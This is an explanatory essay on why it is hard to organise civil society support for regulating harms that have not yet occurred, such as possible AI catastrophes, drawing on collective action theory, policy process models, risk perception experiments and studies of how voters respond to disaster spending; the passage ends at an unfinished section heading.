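# Building civil society support for regulating risks that have not yet materialised

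## Why risks without victims are hard to organise around

Civil society consists of organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions, churches, professional bodies, campaign groups and the families of victims. These groups often press governments to regulate dangerous products, usually after a product has hurt somebody. Some campaigns seek rules against a harm that nobody has suffered yet, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now the main case. Supporters of early rules argue that with the gravest dangers, the first victims may come too late for anyone to learn from them. Opponents argue that rules against hypothetical harms tend to miss their target and impose immediate costs. Whoever is right, campaigners for early regulation lack most of the material that other campaigners rely on.

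The thalidomide case shows what victims give a campaign to work with. Distillers, the company that sold the sedative in Britain, withdrew it in 1961 after it had damaged hundreds of children in the womb. Ruth Blue's *Families fighting for justice* recounts how the parents found each other, largely through newspaper appeals, and in October 1962 founded a national society, which had 425 members by the end of 1963. The press photographed the children. The families also had a company to blame. The National Archives' *Thalidomide* reproduces a poster from about 1971 that names Distillers and urges the public to stop drinking its gin. Even so, the final settlement came only in 1973. Someone who predicts that a new technology will do comparable damage has little more than a forecast, and the firm that makes the technology can truthfully reply that it has hurt no one.

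Groups that fear an AI catastrophe some years from now have no victims' families to speak for them, unlike campaigners against chatbot harms to children. In April 2026, parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or breakdowns wrote to the leaders of two US Senate committees. "For us, this issue is not abstract," they said in the letter, which was obtained by Axios for *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). Days later they watched the Senate Judiciary Committee vote 22–0 for the GUARD Act, a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* attributes the result to the families' testimony.

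### The anticipatory problem

The political scientist Rob DeLeo, in *Anticipatory Policymaking*, calls a matter of this second kind an anticipatory problem. It is on the political agenda because people are concerned about a possible future catastrophe, not because they have already suffered harm. The book's three cases are nanotechnology (engineering materials at the molecular scale), pandemic influenza and global warming. In an earlier version of the idea, *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (2010), DeLeo stressed that such problems are marked by acute uncertainty.

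Influenza is the most instructive of the three for campaigners because governments did act. *The International Response to Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2008) counted 245 reported human deaths from the H5N1 bird flu virus since 2003, no human pandemic, and more than $2 billion of public money for the response. DeLeo's explanation relies on indicators, the running measures of a problem. He told Meg Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster* that disease has unusually good ones because officials can count cases and deaths and project them forward. Campaigners on AI have no count that both sides accept as a measure of how near a catastrophe is.

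The bird flu response also caused losses for identifiable people. Authorities culled huge numbers of poultry and restructured markets, which affected the livelihoods of millions. Opponents of an anticipatory measure can therefore often point to someone who is losing money today, while its supporters cannot point to anyone the risk has already harmed.

Support for action on a present harm does not automatically carry over to a predicted one, even when both go by the same name. "Bird flu" meant both a disease that was already killing poultry and a possible human pandemic. "AI" now covers both the chatbot cases before American courts and possible disasters that no system has caused.

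People who argue about future risks tend to confuse three properties: distance in time, low probability and lack of precedent. Much of the damage from global warming is likely but decades away, so the political difficulty is that people must pay now for benefits that arrive much later. A serious accident at a given nuclear reactor is unlikely in any one year, but it could happen tomorrow, and people can easily picture one because of Chernobyl and Fukushima. The difficulty there is that most years pass without an accident, so the people who call the precautions excessive seem to be right.

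The destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial gases, had no precedent. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports that scientists had predicted the loss and one site in Antarctica had measured a decline before aircraft measurements showed that it was widespread. Until then the case rested on chemistry, with no earlier episode from which to estimate a rate. The worst outcomes that AI campaigners describe also have no precedent. People dispute whether those outcomes are also distant or improbable, and showing that the danger could come soon does not answer an opponent who thinks it very unlikely.

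### Opinion, salience, coalitions and news attention

Campaigners try to win over opinion, raise salience and build an advocacy coalition. Opinion is the side people take when asked. Salience is how much weight they give the issue when they vote or act. An advocacy coalition is a set of groups, officials, experts and journalists who share core beliefs about an issue and coordinate over years to change policy. Campaigners can also seek news attention, the amount of coverage an issue gets, but they do not control it. Researchers often measure news attention by counting stories. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) counted *New York Times* stories about infectious diseases and used entries in the Congressional Record to track the attention of Congress, but neither count measures whether readers cared about the issue.

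Each of the four can exist without the others. Disaster preparedness has public support but little salience. People ask officials to stave off threats, DeLeo told Murphy, but legislators don't give those officials the money to prepare, and spending on relief far exceeds spending on preparedness. Thalidomide was highly salient to the affected families before they had an organisation. Organised experts can work for years on a problem that the public ignores. Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that when data are scarce, a problem normally stays among specialists unless something makes it salient.

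An issue can get heavy news coverage while opinion on it stays divided. School shootings in the United States dominate the news and the congressional agenda but seldom lead to new law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side uses the moment to flood the debate with its own account of the problem. Attention also does not go to the largest dangers first. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a paper on slow-building crises, points out that the public, the press and politicians can attend to only so many problems at once, and that some they neglect could do far more damage than the ones they discuss.

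Victims help a cause get legislators' attention, but that may not be enough to pass a law, since its opponents usually have that attention already. In April 2026, about 60 parents who say that technology platforms harmed or killed their children gathered at the US Capitol around 150 roses, each standing for a dead child. *Big Tech or families?* (Duffy, 2026) reports that many of them had made the same appeal for years while federal bills stalled. Dozens of bills to regulate social media had failed by then. *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* (Kang) attributes this to industry lobbying and to concern for teenagers' freedom of speech, an objection that testimony about harm does not remove. The GUARD Act passed its committee vote unanimously but was still waiting for the full Senate on May 21, according to *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando,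 2026).

### Events, windows and frames

Much of the theory about how neglected problems reach governments centres on focusing events, which are sudden, rare, harmful events that draw attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely. Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Two parts of his definition, as DeLeo and colleagues quote it, matter for anticipatory problems. The event need not do much harm if it reveals the possibility of future harm. Birkland also speaks only of "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will draw attention.

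DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 does not meet the definition of a focusing event, because the pandemic unfolded over months, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere instead of in one place. A technology whose harms build up gradually might never produce one.

In the AI debate, a limited incident that might lead people to act against a larger danger of the same kind is usually called a "warning shot". AI Impacts also records a stricter sense, in which the incident must itself be a global catastrophe. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports that many researchers expect costly rules to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near-misses. That expectation is uncomfortable for people trying to prevent such incidents.

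An event helps only if campaigners can use it in time. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, so that a law can pass. Kingdon described these as three separate streams, which policy entrepreneurs (people who invest time and money in a proposal) try to join while the window is open. The American drug law of 1962 fits this model. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) describes how Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices and advertising, when the news about thalidomide led both houses to pass a reworked bill unanimously.

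Multiple streams theory fits so many cases that it may rule out very little. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work within the theory, acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* the criticism that scholars use its terms without agreeing on what they mean.

When a risk has no precedent, a chance to regulate it may also come before anyone has a proposal ready. Hemesath and Wenzelburger suggest that policymakers then fall back on a rule of thumb, such as the precautionary principle (roughly, restrict first and wait for proof of safety). Which rule they pick depends on their own values, national culture and the circumstances of the moment, and later findings can easily undermine the resulting policy. Hemesath and Wenzelburger have not tested this hypothesis. If it holds, supporters of early regulation have reason to prepare detailed proposals in advance, and opponents have reason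 to distrust laws that legislators write in a hurry about something nobody understands.

How lawmakers interpret an event depends on how it is framed. To frame an event is to define the problem, identify who caused it, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy, according to the communication scholar Robert Entman, whose definition Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces. Senator Josh Hawley, the chief sponsor of the GUARD Act, calls what chatbots did to teenagers "grooming". Listeners who accept that word will see the companies as culprits and keeping minors away from companion chatbots as the obvious remedy. The companies reply that they have added safety features and parental controls, which frames the same deaths as a reason to improve the product. Campaigners on a future risk also need a frame, but they have to name the cause of a harm that has not happened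 yet.

### The prevention paradox

If campaigners win rules that work, they face the prevention paradox: successful prevention leaves no visible harm, so it looks like a false alarm. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who coined the phrase, used it slightly differently. As *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* restates it, his point was that a measure can bring large benefits to a population while offering little to each participant, so public support may be weak. In both senses, the people who benefit have no particular reason to feel grateful. Simon Chapman (2001) remarks in *The paradox of prevention* that nobody wakes up and thanks a road safety committee for yesterday's uneventful drive.

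Controlling an epidemic can make its risks harder to see. If a disease often puts people in hospital and beds are few, controls must keep infections very low to keep hospitals from overflowing. *Mechanics of pandemics* explains that at that level most people do not know anyone who is ill, so their own experience suggests that the controls are pointless. A physician quoted in *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, a study of Israel's 2013 polio campaign, says that persuading people to get vaccinated would have been much easier after an actual case.

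When prevention succeeds, no harm occurs, so campaigners struggle to show that their warnings were right. This also gives an excuse to campaigners whose warnings were simply wrong, because they can claim credit for the same absence of harm. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from elsewhere, such as a comparable place that took no precautions. For a global risk that has never occurred, there may be no such place.

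### Kinds of evidence

Research on these campaigns comes from several disciplines, and their methods fail in different ways.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why some groups organise easily and others do not | Loose terms can fit almost any outcome |
| Experiments on judgement | How people weigh prevention against relief | Choices in a study often cost the participant little |
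| Statistics on disasters | Whether policy tends to change after many events | Other causes act at the same time |
| History | How a particular rule came about | Writers pick cases whose endings they know |
| News analysis | How much coverage a risk gets, and in what terms | Coverage does not reveal what readers think |
| Polls | Which side people take and what they rank first | Answers shift with wording, and many respondents have barely considered the issue |
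| Randomised message tests | Whether one message persuades more than another | Effects may fade, and no opponent answers back |
| Case comparisons | What separates risks that won rules from risks that did not | Few cases and many differences |
| Campaign record | What groups did, spent and won | Nobody knows what would have happened without them |

When prevention succeeds, the event researchers would want to measure doesn't happen. Randomised trials are the strongest test of whether a measure works, but *Measuring the effectiveness of prevention* observes that they may be impossible to run on preventive health programmes. DeLeo met the same problem with bird flu. He told Murphy that nobody could test the pandemic plans against an outbreak "because we didn't have one." Researchers can still count laws, budgets, votes and news stories, which can help to show whether campaigners got the rules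 they wanted, but not whether those rules prevented anything.

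## What political theory predicts

Most people who would gain from a safety rule do nothing to get it passed. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins cleaner air, everyone breathes it, including people who never helped, and one person's help rarely decides whether the campaign wins. Each person therefore does better by leaving the work to others. Olson wrote that unless a group is small, or can coerce its members or give them some other reason to contribute, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" (quoted by Elinor Ostrom).

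Small groups escape this problem more easily because organising costs less, each contribution counts for more, and each member gets a larger share of the gain, according to teaching slides from UC San Diego. In an industry with few firms, one company may gain enough from lobbying to pay for it even if its rivals contribute nothing. Large groups can organise too, if they offer members something that outsiders do not get. In Econlib's summary of Olson's "by-product theory", an organisation sells its members a service and spends the surplus on lobbying. A union or a medical association that already collects dues can campaign on a future risk in this way. A group founded only to prevent a catastrophe has little to sell, so it needs donors, or volunteers who care about the cause.

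Taken literally, Olson's argument rules out some laws that exist. Melnick explains that it implies lawmakers will hear too little from citizens about clean air, because each citizen gains only a little from it while a few companies bear most of the cost. Yet the United States has a Clean Air Act, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases that destroy ozone. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, points out that either Olson's theory is wrong or these laws were really favours to special interests.

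### Four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson had a less pessimistic theory. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought economists were misguided in believing that industries "capture" their regulators and use them for their own ends, and in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the idea. He then sorted policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

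| Type | Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Example | Usual politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | Many | Few | River and harbour projects | The beneficiaries lobby and hardly anyone resists |
| Interest group politics | Few | Few | Telecommunications | Two organised sides fight |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Welfare increases | General opinion matters most |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Few | Many | Closing loopholes | The policy fails unless somebody rouses the public |

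A rule that makes a few firms pay to prevent a general catastrophe is an example of what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, in which a small group bears the costs of a policy and the public benefits. Wilson thought such rules could pass when a skilled advocate exposed a scandal or used a crisis to put the opponents on the defensive, as Senator Estes Kefauver did when the thalidomide scandal helped him pass stricter drug regulation in 1962. Campaigners concerned about a harm that has not yet happened face the same kind of opponents but have no such scandal to use against them.

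Campaigners may be able to change the type of politics they are in, and a Princeton University teaching chapter is meant to teach students how. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private groups oppose a rule in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes to "fight fire with fire". For instance, a company that sells safety tests would profit from a rule that makes testing compulsory. Its support would give the campaign an organised ally with money at stake, making the contest more like interest group politics. The drawback is that the company will want the rule whether or not the tests prevent anything.

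### One rule in numbers

Suppose five firms sell a technology that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion loss, which 330 million people would share equally. A proposed rule would remove the risk and cost the firms $2 billion a year in total. Its expected benefit, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion a year, five times the cost.

Each person's share of the benefit is about $30 a year, and each firm's share of the cost is $400 million a year. Lobbying that shifts the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point is therefore worth $4 million a year to each firm, enough to pay for many lobbyists, but only 30 cents to each member of the public. The public's total is $100 million, against $20 million for the five firms, but nobody has a practical way to collect 30 cents from each person. The AI industry, by contrast, already pays for political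 campaigning.

Olson's theory predicts weaker organisation around a future harm than around a present one, even when the expected cost is identical. If a product injured 1,000 people a year and cost each of them $10 million, the total would be the same $10 billion a year. But every victim would know they had been hurt and would have a lot at stake, and they could look for one another as the thalidomide parents did. Before a catastrophe, everyone has the same small stake and nobody has a special reason to lead.

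Opponents can also dispute the probability of catastrophe, because the benefit depends on an estimate while the firms' costs will appear in their accounts. The rule breaks even if the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5,000. At 1 in 10,000, the expected benefit is only $1 billion a year, half of what the rule costs. Waiting will not settle the argument quickly, because even if the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe. By then the firms would have paid $20 billion, and the prevention paradox would make the rule look like a waste.

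This reasoning assumes that people care only about their own money. Many volunteers don't, and some campaigns win because of them. The arithmetic is therefore better at predicting which side will organise easily than which side will win.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Olson's citizens know that the rule would help them, but they leave the work to others. When the risk is a rare catastrophe, people may not even want the rule. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, treats the neglect of rare catastrophes as a separate problem from the familiar tragedy of the commons, in which many users gradually deplete something they share, such as a fishery. People can see a fishery shrinking, and societies can learn from experience to manage it. A rare catastrophe may come without warning and leave little chance to respond. Wiener attributes the neglect to what he calls the unavailability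 heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called availability. Unavailability is the reverse, where people underestimate a risk, such as a catastrophe that has never occurred, because they can't think of any examples. Someone who therefore rounds a 1 in 1,000 chance down to zero will value the rule at nothing instead of $30.

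Mass numbing means that concern grows more slowly than the loss. A $10 trillion loss is a thousand times as large as a $10 billion loss. If it arouses only a hundred times as much concern, people will react as if it were a $1 trillion loss and value the rule at $1 billion a year, half its cost. Wiener (2010), in *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, credits the idea to the psychologist Paul Slovic and contrasts it with a "catastrophe premium", meaning extra concern for the very largest losses.

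Underdeterrence occurs when a firm could cause more harm than it can pay for, because the prospect of paying damages then gives it too little reason to be careful without a new rule. A firm worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion. If one such firm would be responsible for the whole catastrophe, its expected liability is $0.5 billion a year rather than $10 billion, and other people carry the remaining 95 per cent of the risk.

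Whether that gap changes a firm's behaviour depends on how many firms there are. A single firm that could remove the risk for $400 million a year would do so to avoid $500 million of expected liability. But suppose all five firms are worth $500 billion and are equally likely to cause the catastrophe. Each then has a 1-in-5,000 chance of causing it, and its expected liability is $100 million, a quarter of what the precautions cost. If each firm could pay the full damages, its expected liability would be $2 billion, and it would take the precautions without the rule. A firm's opposition to the rule is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks its product is. Even a firm that accepted the 1-in-1,000 estimate would be $300 million a year better off without the rule.

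Wiener adds that firms which expect a government bailout have even less reason to be careful. Insurance does not solve this problem either. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, on laboratory work that could start a pandemic, says that even the largest reinsurers could not absorb the worst losses, so the state or the public would have to. For the same reason, insurers would not cover nuclear risks until the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The paper proposes explicitly capping liability at a large sum for the whole industry. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* recommends using liability, regulation and risk-based taxes to reduce such risks to an efficient level, but warns that eliminating a source of catastrophe, for instance by banning deepwater drilling, will often be undesirable.

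Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early against unprecedented catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience with them. Uncertainty alone is a weaker argument, because many ordinary risks are uncertain too. But he does not think every imaginable disaster deserves a rule. As campaigners ask governments to consider less probable disasters, more scenarios qualify, and governments cannot act on all of them. Precautions can also create new dangers. In the 2005 review, he gives the example that trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Campaigners for a rule against one catastrophe therefore need to explain why it should come before the others and what dangers the rule itself might create.

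### Streams, coalitions and punctuations

Olson, Wilson and Wiener help to explain who will organise, but they say less about timing. Three theories of the policy process address timing: Kingdon's multiple streams, the advocacy coalition framework and punctuated equilibrium theory. They differ on how much a shock matters.

In Kingdon's account, the problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems because of an indicator, an event or complaints about an existing programme. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists circulate and revise for years, and those that look workable and acceptable survive. The political stream includes the public mood, election results and pressure from organised groups. Because the streams are separate, specialists can have a good proposal ready years before politicians want it.

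A change of government or the scheduled expiry of an old law can open a policy window without a disaster. Campaigners on a future harm have to rely more on openings like these, and on indicators if they can find any. Kingdon also thought that an event seldom carries an issue very far by itself, and mostly reinforces a worry that people already had. If so, years of apparently fruitless warnings may help determine how people interpret the first serious incident.

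The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain disputes that last a decade or more. They distinguish three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how to weigh liberty against safety, and people rarely give them up. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one area of policy, and include views on how serious the problem is, what causes it, and whether government should step in. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets and deadlines. Coalitions form around policy core beliefs and bargain over the details. In the AI debate, one policy core question is whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, and one secondary question is how large a model must be before a testing rule applies.

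The framework now describes four routes to major policy change. A shock may come from outside the policy area, such as a recession or a change of government, or from inside it, such as an accident. The coalitions may also learn from evidence over many years, or negotiate because the stalemate has become painful for both. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith originally treated an outside shock as necessary for major change, though not sufficient, and later versions relaxed this requirement. Even a severe shock leads to major change only if a coalition exploits it, by winning new allies or shaking the confidence of the side in charge.

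People also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. This should make policy core beliefs especially hard to change when there is no damage to measure. The framework therefore predicts that coalitions will argue for a long time over any risk that has not yet materialised, and that what they learn will mostly concern details. When an incident does occur, one coalition will see it as a warning of catastrophe and the other as an ordinary accident that engineers can fix.

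Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They observed that policies tend to stay much the same for long periods and then change a great deal at once. Politicians have limited attention, so they leave most policy to a small circle of officials, experts and industry representatives. A favourable public image of the policy protects this circle, which Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Critics try to damage that image and take the issue somewhere the monopoly does not control, such as a court, a state legislature or a different committee. Each success attracts attention and new critics, and the monopoly may collapse quickly.

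On this theory, the size of a shock is a poor guide to the size of the change that follows, because a minor event can end a monopoly that critics have already weakened, while a major one may not end a secure monopoly. Baumgartner and Jones found that nuclear power in the United States had lost its favourable image before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is encouraging for people who want rules before a disaster, but the theory does not predict when a monopoly will end.

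If an AI system shut down a hospital's computers for a day and a few patients came to harm, a follower of Kingdon would ask whether a bill was ready and whether politicians were willing to pass it. A user of the advocacy coalition framework would check whether the incident had moved money, allies or votes from one side to the other. A follower of Baumgartner and Jones would look at the years before the incident and might conclude that the law would have changed anyway. All three theories are loose enough to fit almost any result, so statistics on many disasters, such as Birkland's, are a better guide to whether shocks usually matter.

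### Availability cascades

Alarm about a risk can also spread without any new evidence. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a process in which talk of a risk makes it seem more likely, which produces more talk. This happens because people who know little about a risk take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence, and because some people, wanting approval, repeat the prevailing view or keep their doubts to themselves. Others then hear fewer reasons for doubt.

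Activists who understand this process may try to start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, a term that also covers companies. Corporations that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise a few strikingly large damages awards.

The size of a campaign can depend heavily on who joins early. In a simple example, ten groups are deciding whether to join, and each has a threshold, the number of other groups that must join before it will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The group with threshold 0 joins on its own, then the group with threshold 1 joins, and so on until all ten have joined. Raising the second group's threshold from 1 to 2 increases the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the campaign then stops at one member, because every remaining group is waiting for at least two others to join.

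The example is a smaller version of one in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Let F(n) be the number of groups whose threshold is n or less. If n groups have joined in one round, F(n) will have joined by the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n. With the original thresholds, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on up to F(9) = 10. After the change, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the coalition stops at one group. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does. A coalition may stay at one group even when nine others were nearly ready to join.

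Members of real groups sometimes act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. In one set of runs with groups of 100 and strict thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a little randomness added, almost all succeeded within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and brought the number acting up to the next person's threshold. Randomness helped much less in groups of ten. A campaign that is waiting for a handful of organisations may therefore be about as fragile as the example suggests, and a mass movement probably less so. These results come from simulations, and nobody has measured the thresholds of the groups that campaign on AI.

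Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical dump. In 1978 alarming newspaper stories prompted a resident, Lois Gibbs, to organise her neighbours. She later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. The governor, in a close re-election race, agreed to relocate 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, at a planned cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

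Several later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, they thought nobody had proved that the dump had ever posed a significant risk. Love Canal also fits Kingdon's theory fairly well, because the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting a clean-up law before the publicity began.

Kuran and Sunstein warn that cascades can lead governments to spend heavily on small risks while neglecting larger ones. They cite American rules on steering columns and space heaters that cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million, and they think cascades explain part of the difference. The costly rules can also outlast the evidence for them, because anyone who questions them becomes unpopular and is unlikely to change many minds alone. As safeguards, they propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis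 and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands.

Opponents of early AI regulation can make good use of this argument. Without a track record of harm, few people can check a frightening claim for themselves, and that is when they are most likely to rely on each other. But Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that cascades can also suppress concern about serious dangers and lead to many deaths, and that campaigns sometimes do good by overcoming public apathy. If the first reports are reassuring, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish. The level of public concern is therefore weak evidence of the size of a risk.

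Leaving the decision to experts also has critics. In *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's later work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people ought to live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis ignores this disagreement. They concede that this might be the best argument for such analysis, since it keeps a divisive fight out of the law, but they would prefer procedures that are both rational and respectful of different world views.

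Wiener objects that the problem with rare catastrophes is too little public concern, not panic. The public tends to worry more than experts about unusual risks that come easily to mind, such as terrorism after an attack, but he expects it to worry less than experts about an extreme risk that has produced no memorable event. His 2010 slides present this as a sketched curve, not survey results. The two positions are compatible because both depend on availability, or how easily people can recall relevant events. Sunstein and Zeckhauser write in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that people are inclined to take excessive precautions when such events come to mind and to slight the risk when they do not. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on such risks, describes the same pattern of too little preparation before an event and overreaction afterwards.

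If that is right, the quality of the rules may depend on when legislators write them. They will be under too little pressure to act before a catastrophe, and afterwards they may be under so much pressure that they don't think the rules through. It is less clear that AI fits this pattern. Films about murderous machines could make the danger easy to imagine even though it has never happened. In a 2005 review, Wiener suggests that Hollywood disasters may instead make the real possibility seem silly. He also cites research in which people exaggerated rare risks that they particularly dreaded. Theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger.

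## Whether people value prevention: experiments and election returns

Whether people neglect a rare danger or exaggerate it depends partly on how they learned about it, as Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). One group of students read descriptions of pairs of gambles that stated the odds. Another group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press drew an outcome from one of the gambles. They could press as often as they liked before making the choice that counted.

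In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points, which resembles paying for prevention, or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had learned from experience by pressing the buttons.

The main reason is that they stopped sampling too early. The typical student drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each button. Someone who draws seven times from the risky gamble has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices from similar experiments. They confirmed the gap between description and experience and found that small samples were its largest cause.

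Weber applied the idea to climate change in a 2006 paper subtitled *Why Global Warming does not Scare us (Yet)*. Climate scientists work from records and models, which are descriptions. Most other people judge by the weather they have lived through, and few had yet suffered anything they could blame on warming. She also argued that worry moves people to act more than statistics do. But she doubted that campaigners should just frighten people, because worry about one danger may displace worry about another, and people often take a single protective step and then stop, even when several would help.

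Nobody has experienced the bad outcome of a risk that has no precedent. Someone who has used a chatbot daily for a year has seen hundreds of harmless outcomes, but these reveal little about what a more capable system might do. Campaigners therefore have to rely on description, but the students who read descriptions were given exact odds, which nobody can provide for an AI catastrophe.

### Dread and signals

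Some dangers that people know only from descriptions alarm them a great deal. *Perception of Risk* (1987), a review by Paul Slovic, reports that students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard, but other people also cared about what kind of hazard it was.

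Slovic grouped these qualities under two headings. People dread a hazard if they feel unable to control it and think it could kill many people at once. They find it unfamiliar if it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Dread mattered more for policy. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to regulate it strictly.

Slovic also observed that the harm an accident does is a poor guide to how people react. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can have large consequences if people see it as a sign of worse to come. The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter and more expensive regulation of nuclear power. People who hope for an AI "warning shot" are counting on a similar reaction. But Baumgartner and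 Jones found that nuclear power had already lost its good image, so people were ready to see the accident as a warning.

These findings make it plausible that people would support early rules on a new and possibly catastrophic technology. However, they come from surveys, where respondents can call a hazard dreadful without giving anything up to prevent it.

### What voters rewarded

Election returns provide a harder test. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) examined whether Americans rewarded presidents for preparing for natural disasters. It combined results from nearly every US county in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. From 1985 to 2004, disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year, in 2008 prices. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, including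 payments to farmers for ruined crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, including flood control and planning for earthquakes.

Healy and Malhotra in effect compared each county with itself at different elections, after allowing for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods does not distort the result. They also controlled for each county's previous vote, because presidents sent more relief to places that had supported them.

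Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Counties that received 1 per cent more preparedness money over two election cycles had 0.105 per cent less damage in the following cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so that reduction amounts to $49.4 million. One per cent of the preparedness money was $6.7 million, which gives an estimated $7.37 of avoided damage for each dollar within a single cycle.

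A levee keeps protecting people after that, but it wears out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6 per cent depreciation and 4 per cent interest a year, so they divided the benefit by about 1.47 for each further four-year cycle. The dollar's benefit is then $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, for a total of about $15.

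That figure is widely quoted but imprecise. The standard error alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, and if governments chose the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would buy less. Other estimates are of the same order. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives $4 to $15, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13. Preparedness spending seems to have been a good investment, but it did not win presidents votes.

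The clearest pattern in Healy and Malhotra's tests was that voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, earned no more votes than preparedness did. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and larger projects did no better. These results do not point to simple impatience, although Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic.

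Almost all preparedness spending also went to public goods, so the data cannot show whether voters dislike spending before a disaster or just prefer direct payments to public goods. The second explanation fits Olson's theory, but it is no more encouraging for campaigners, because a rule to prevent an AI catastrophe would not give voters direct payments either.

Healy and Malhotra found one exception. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities between $500,000 and $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points better for the Democrats in those counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people rewarding prevention they can see.

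### What people say they want

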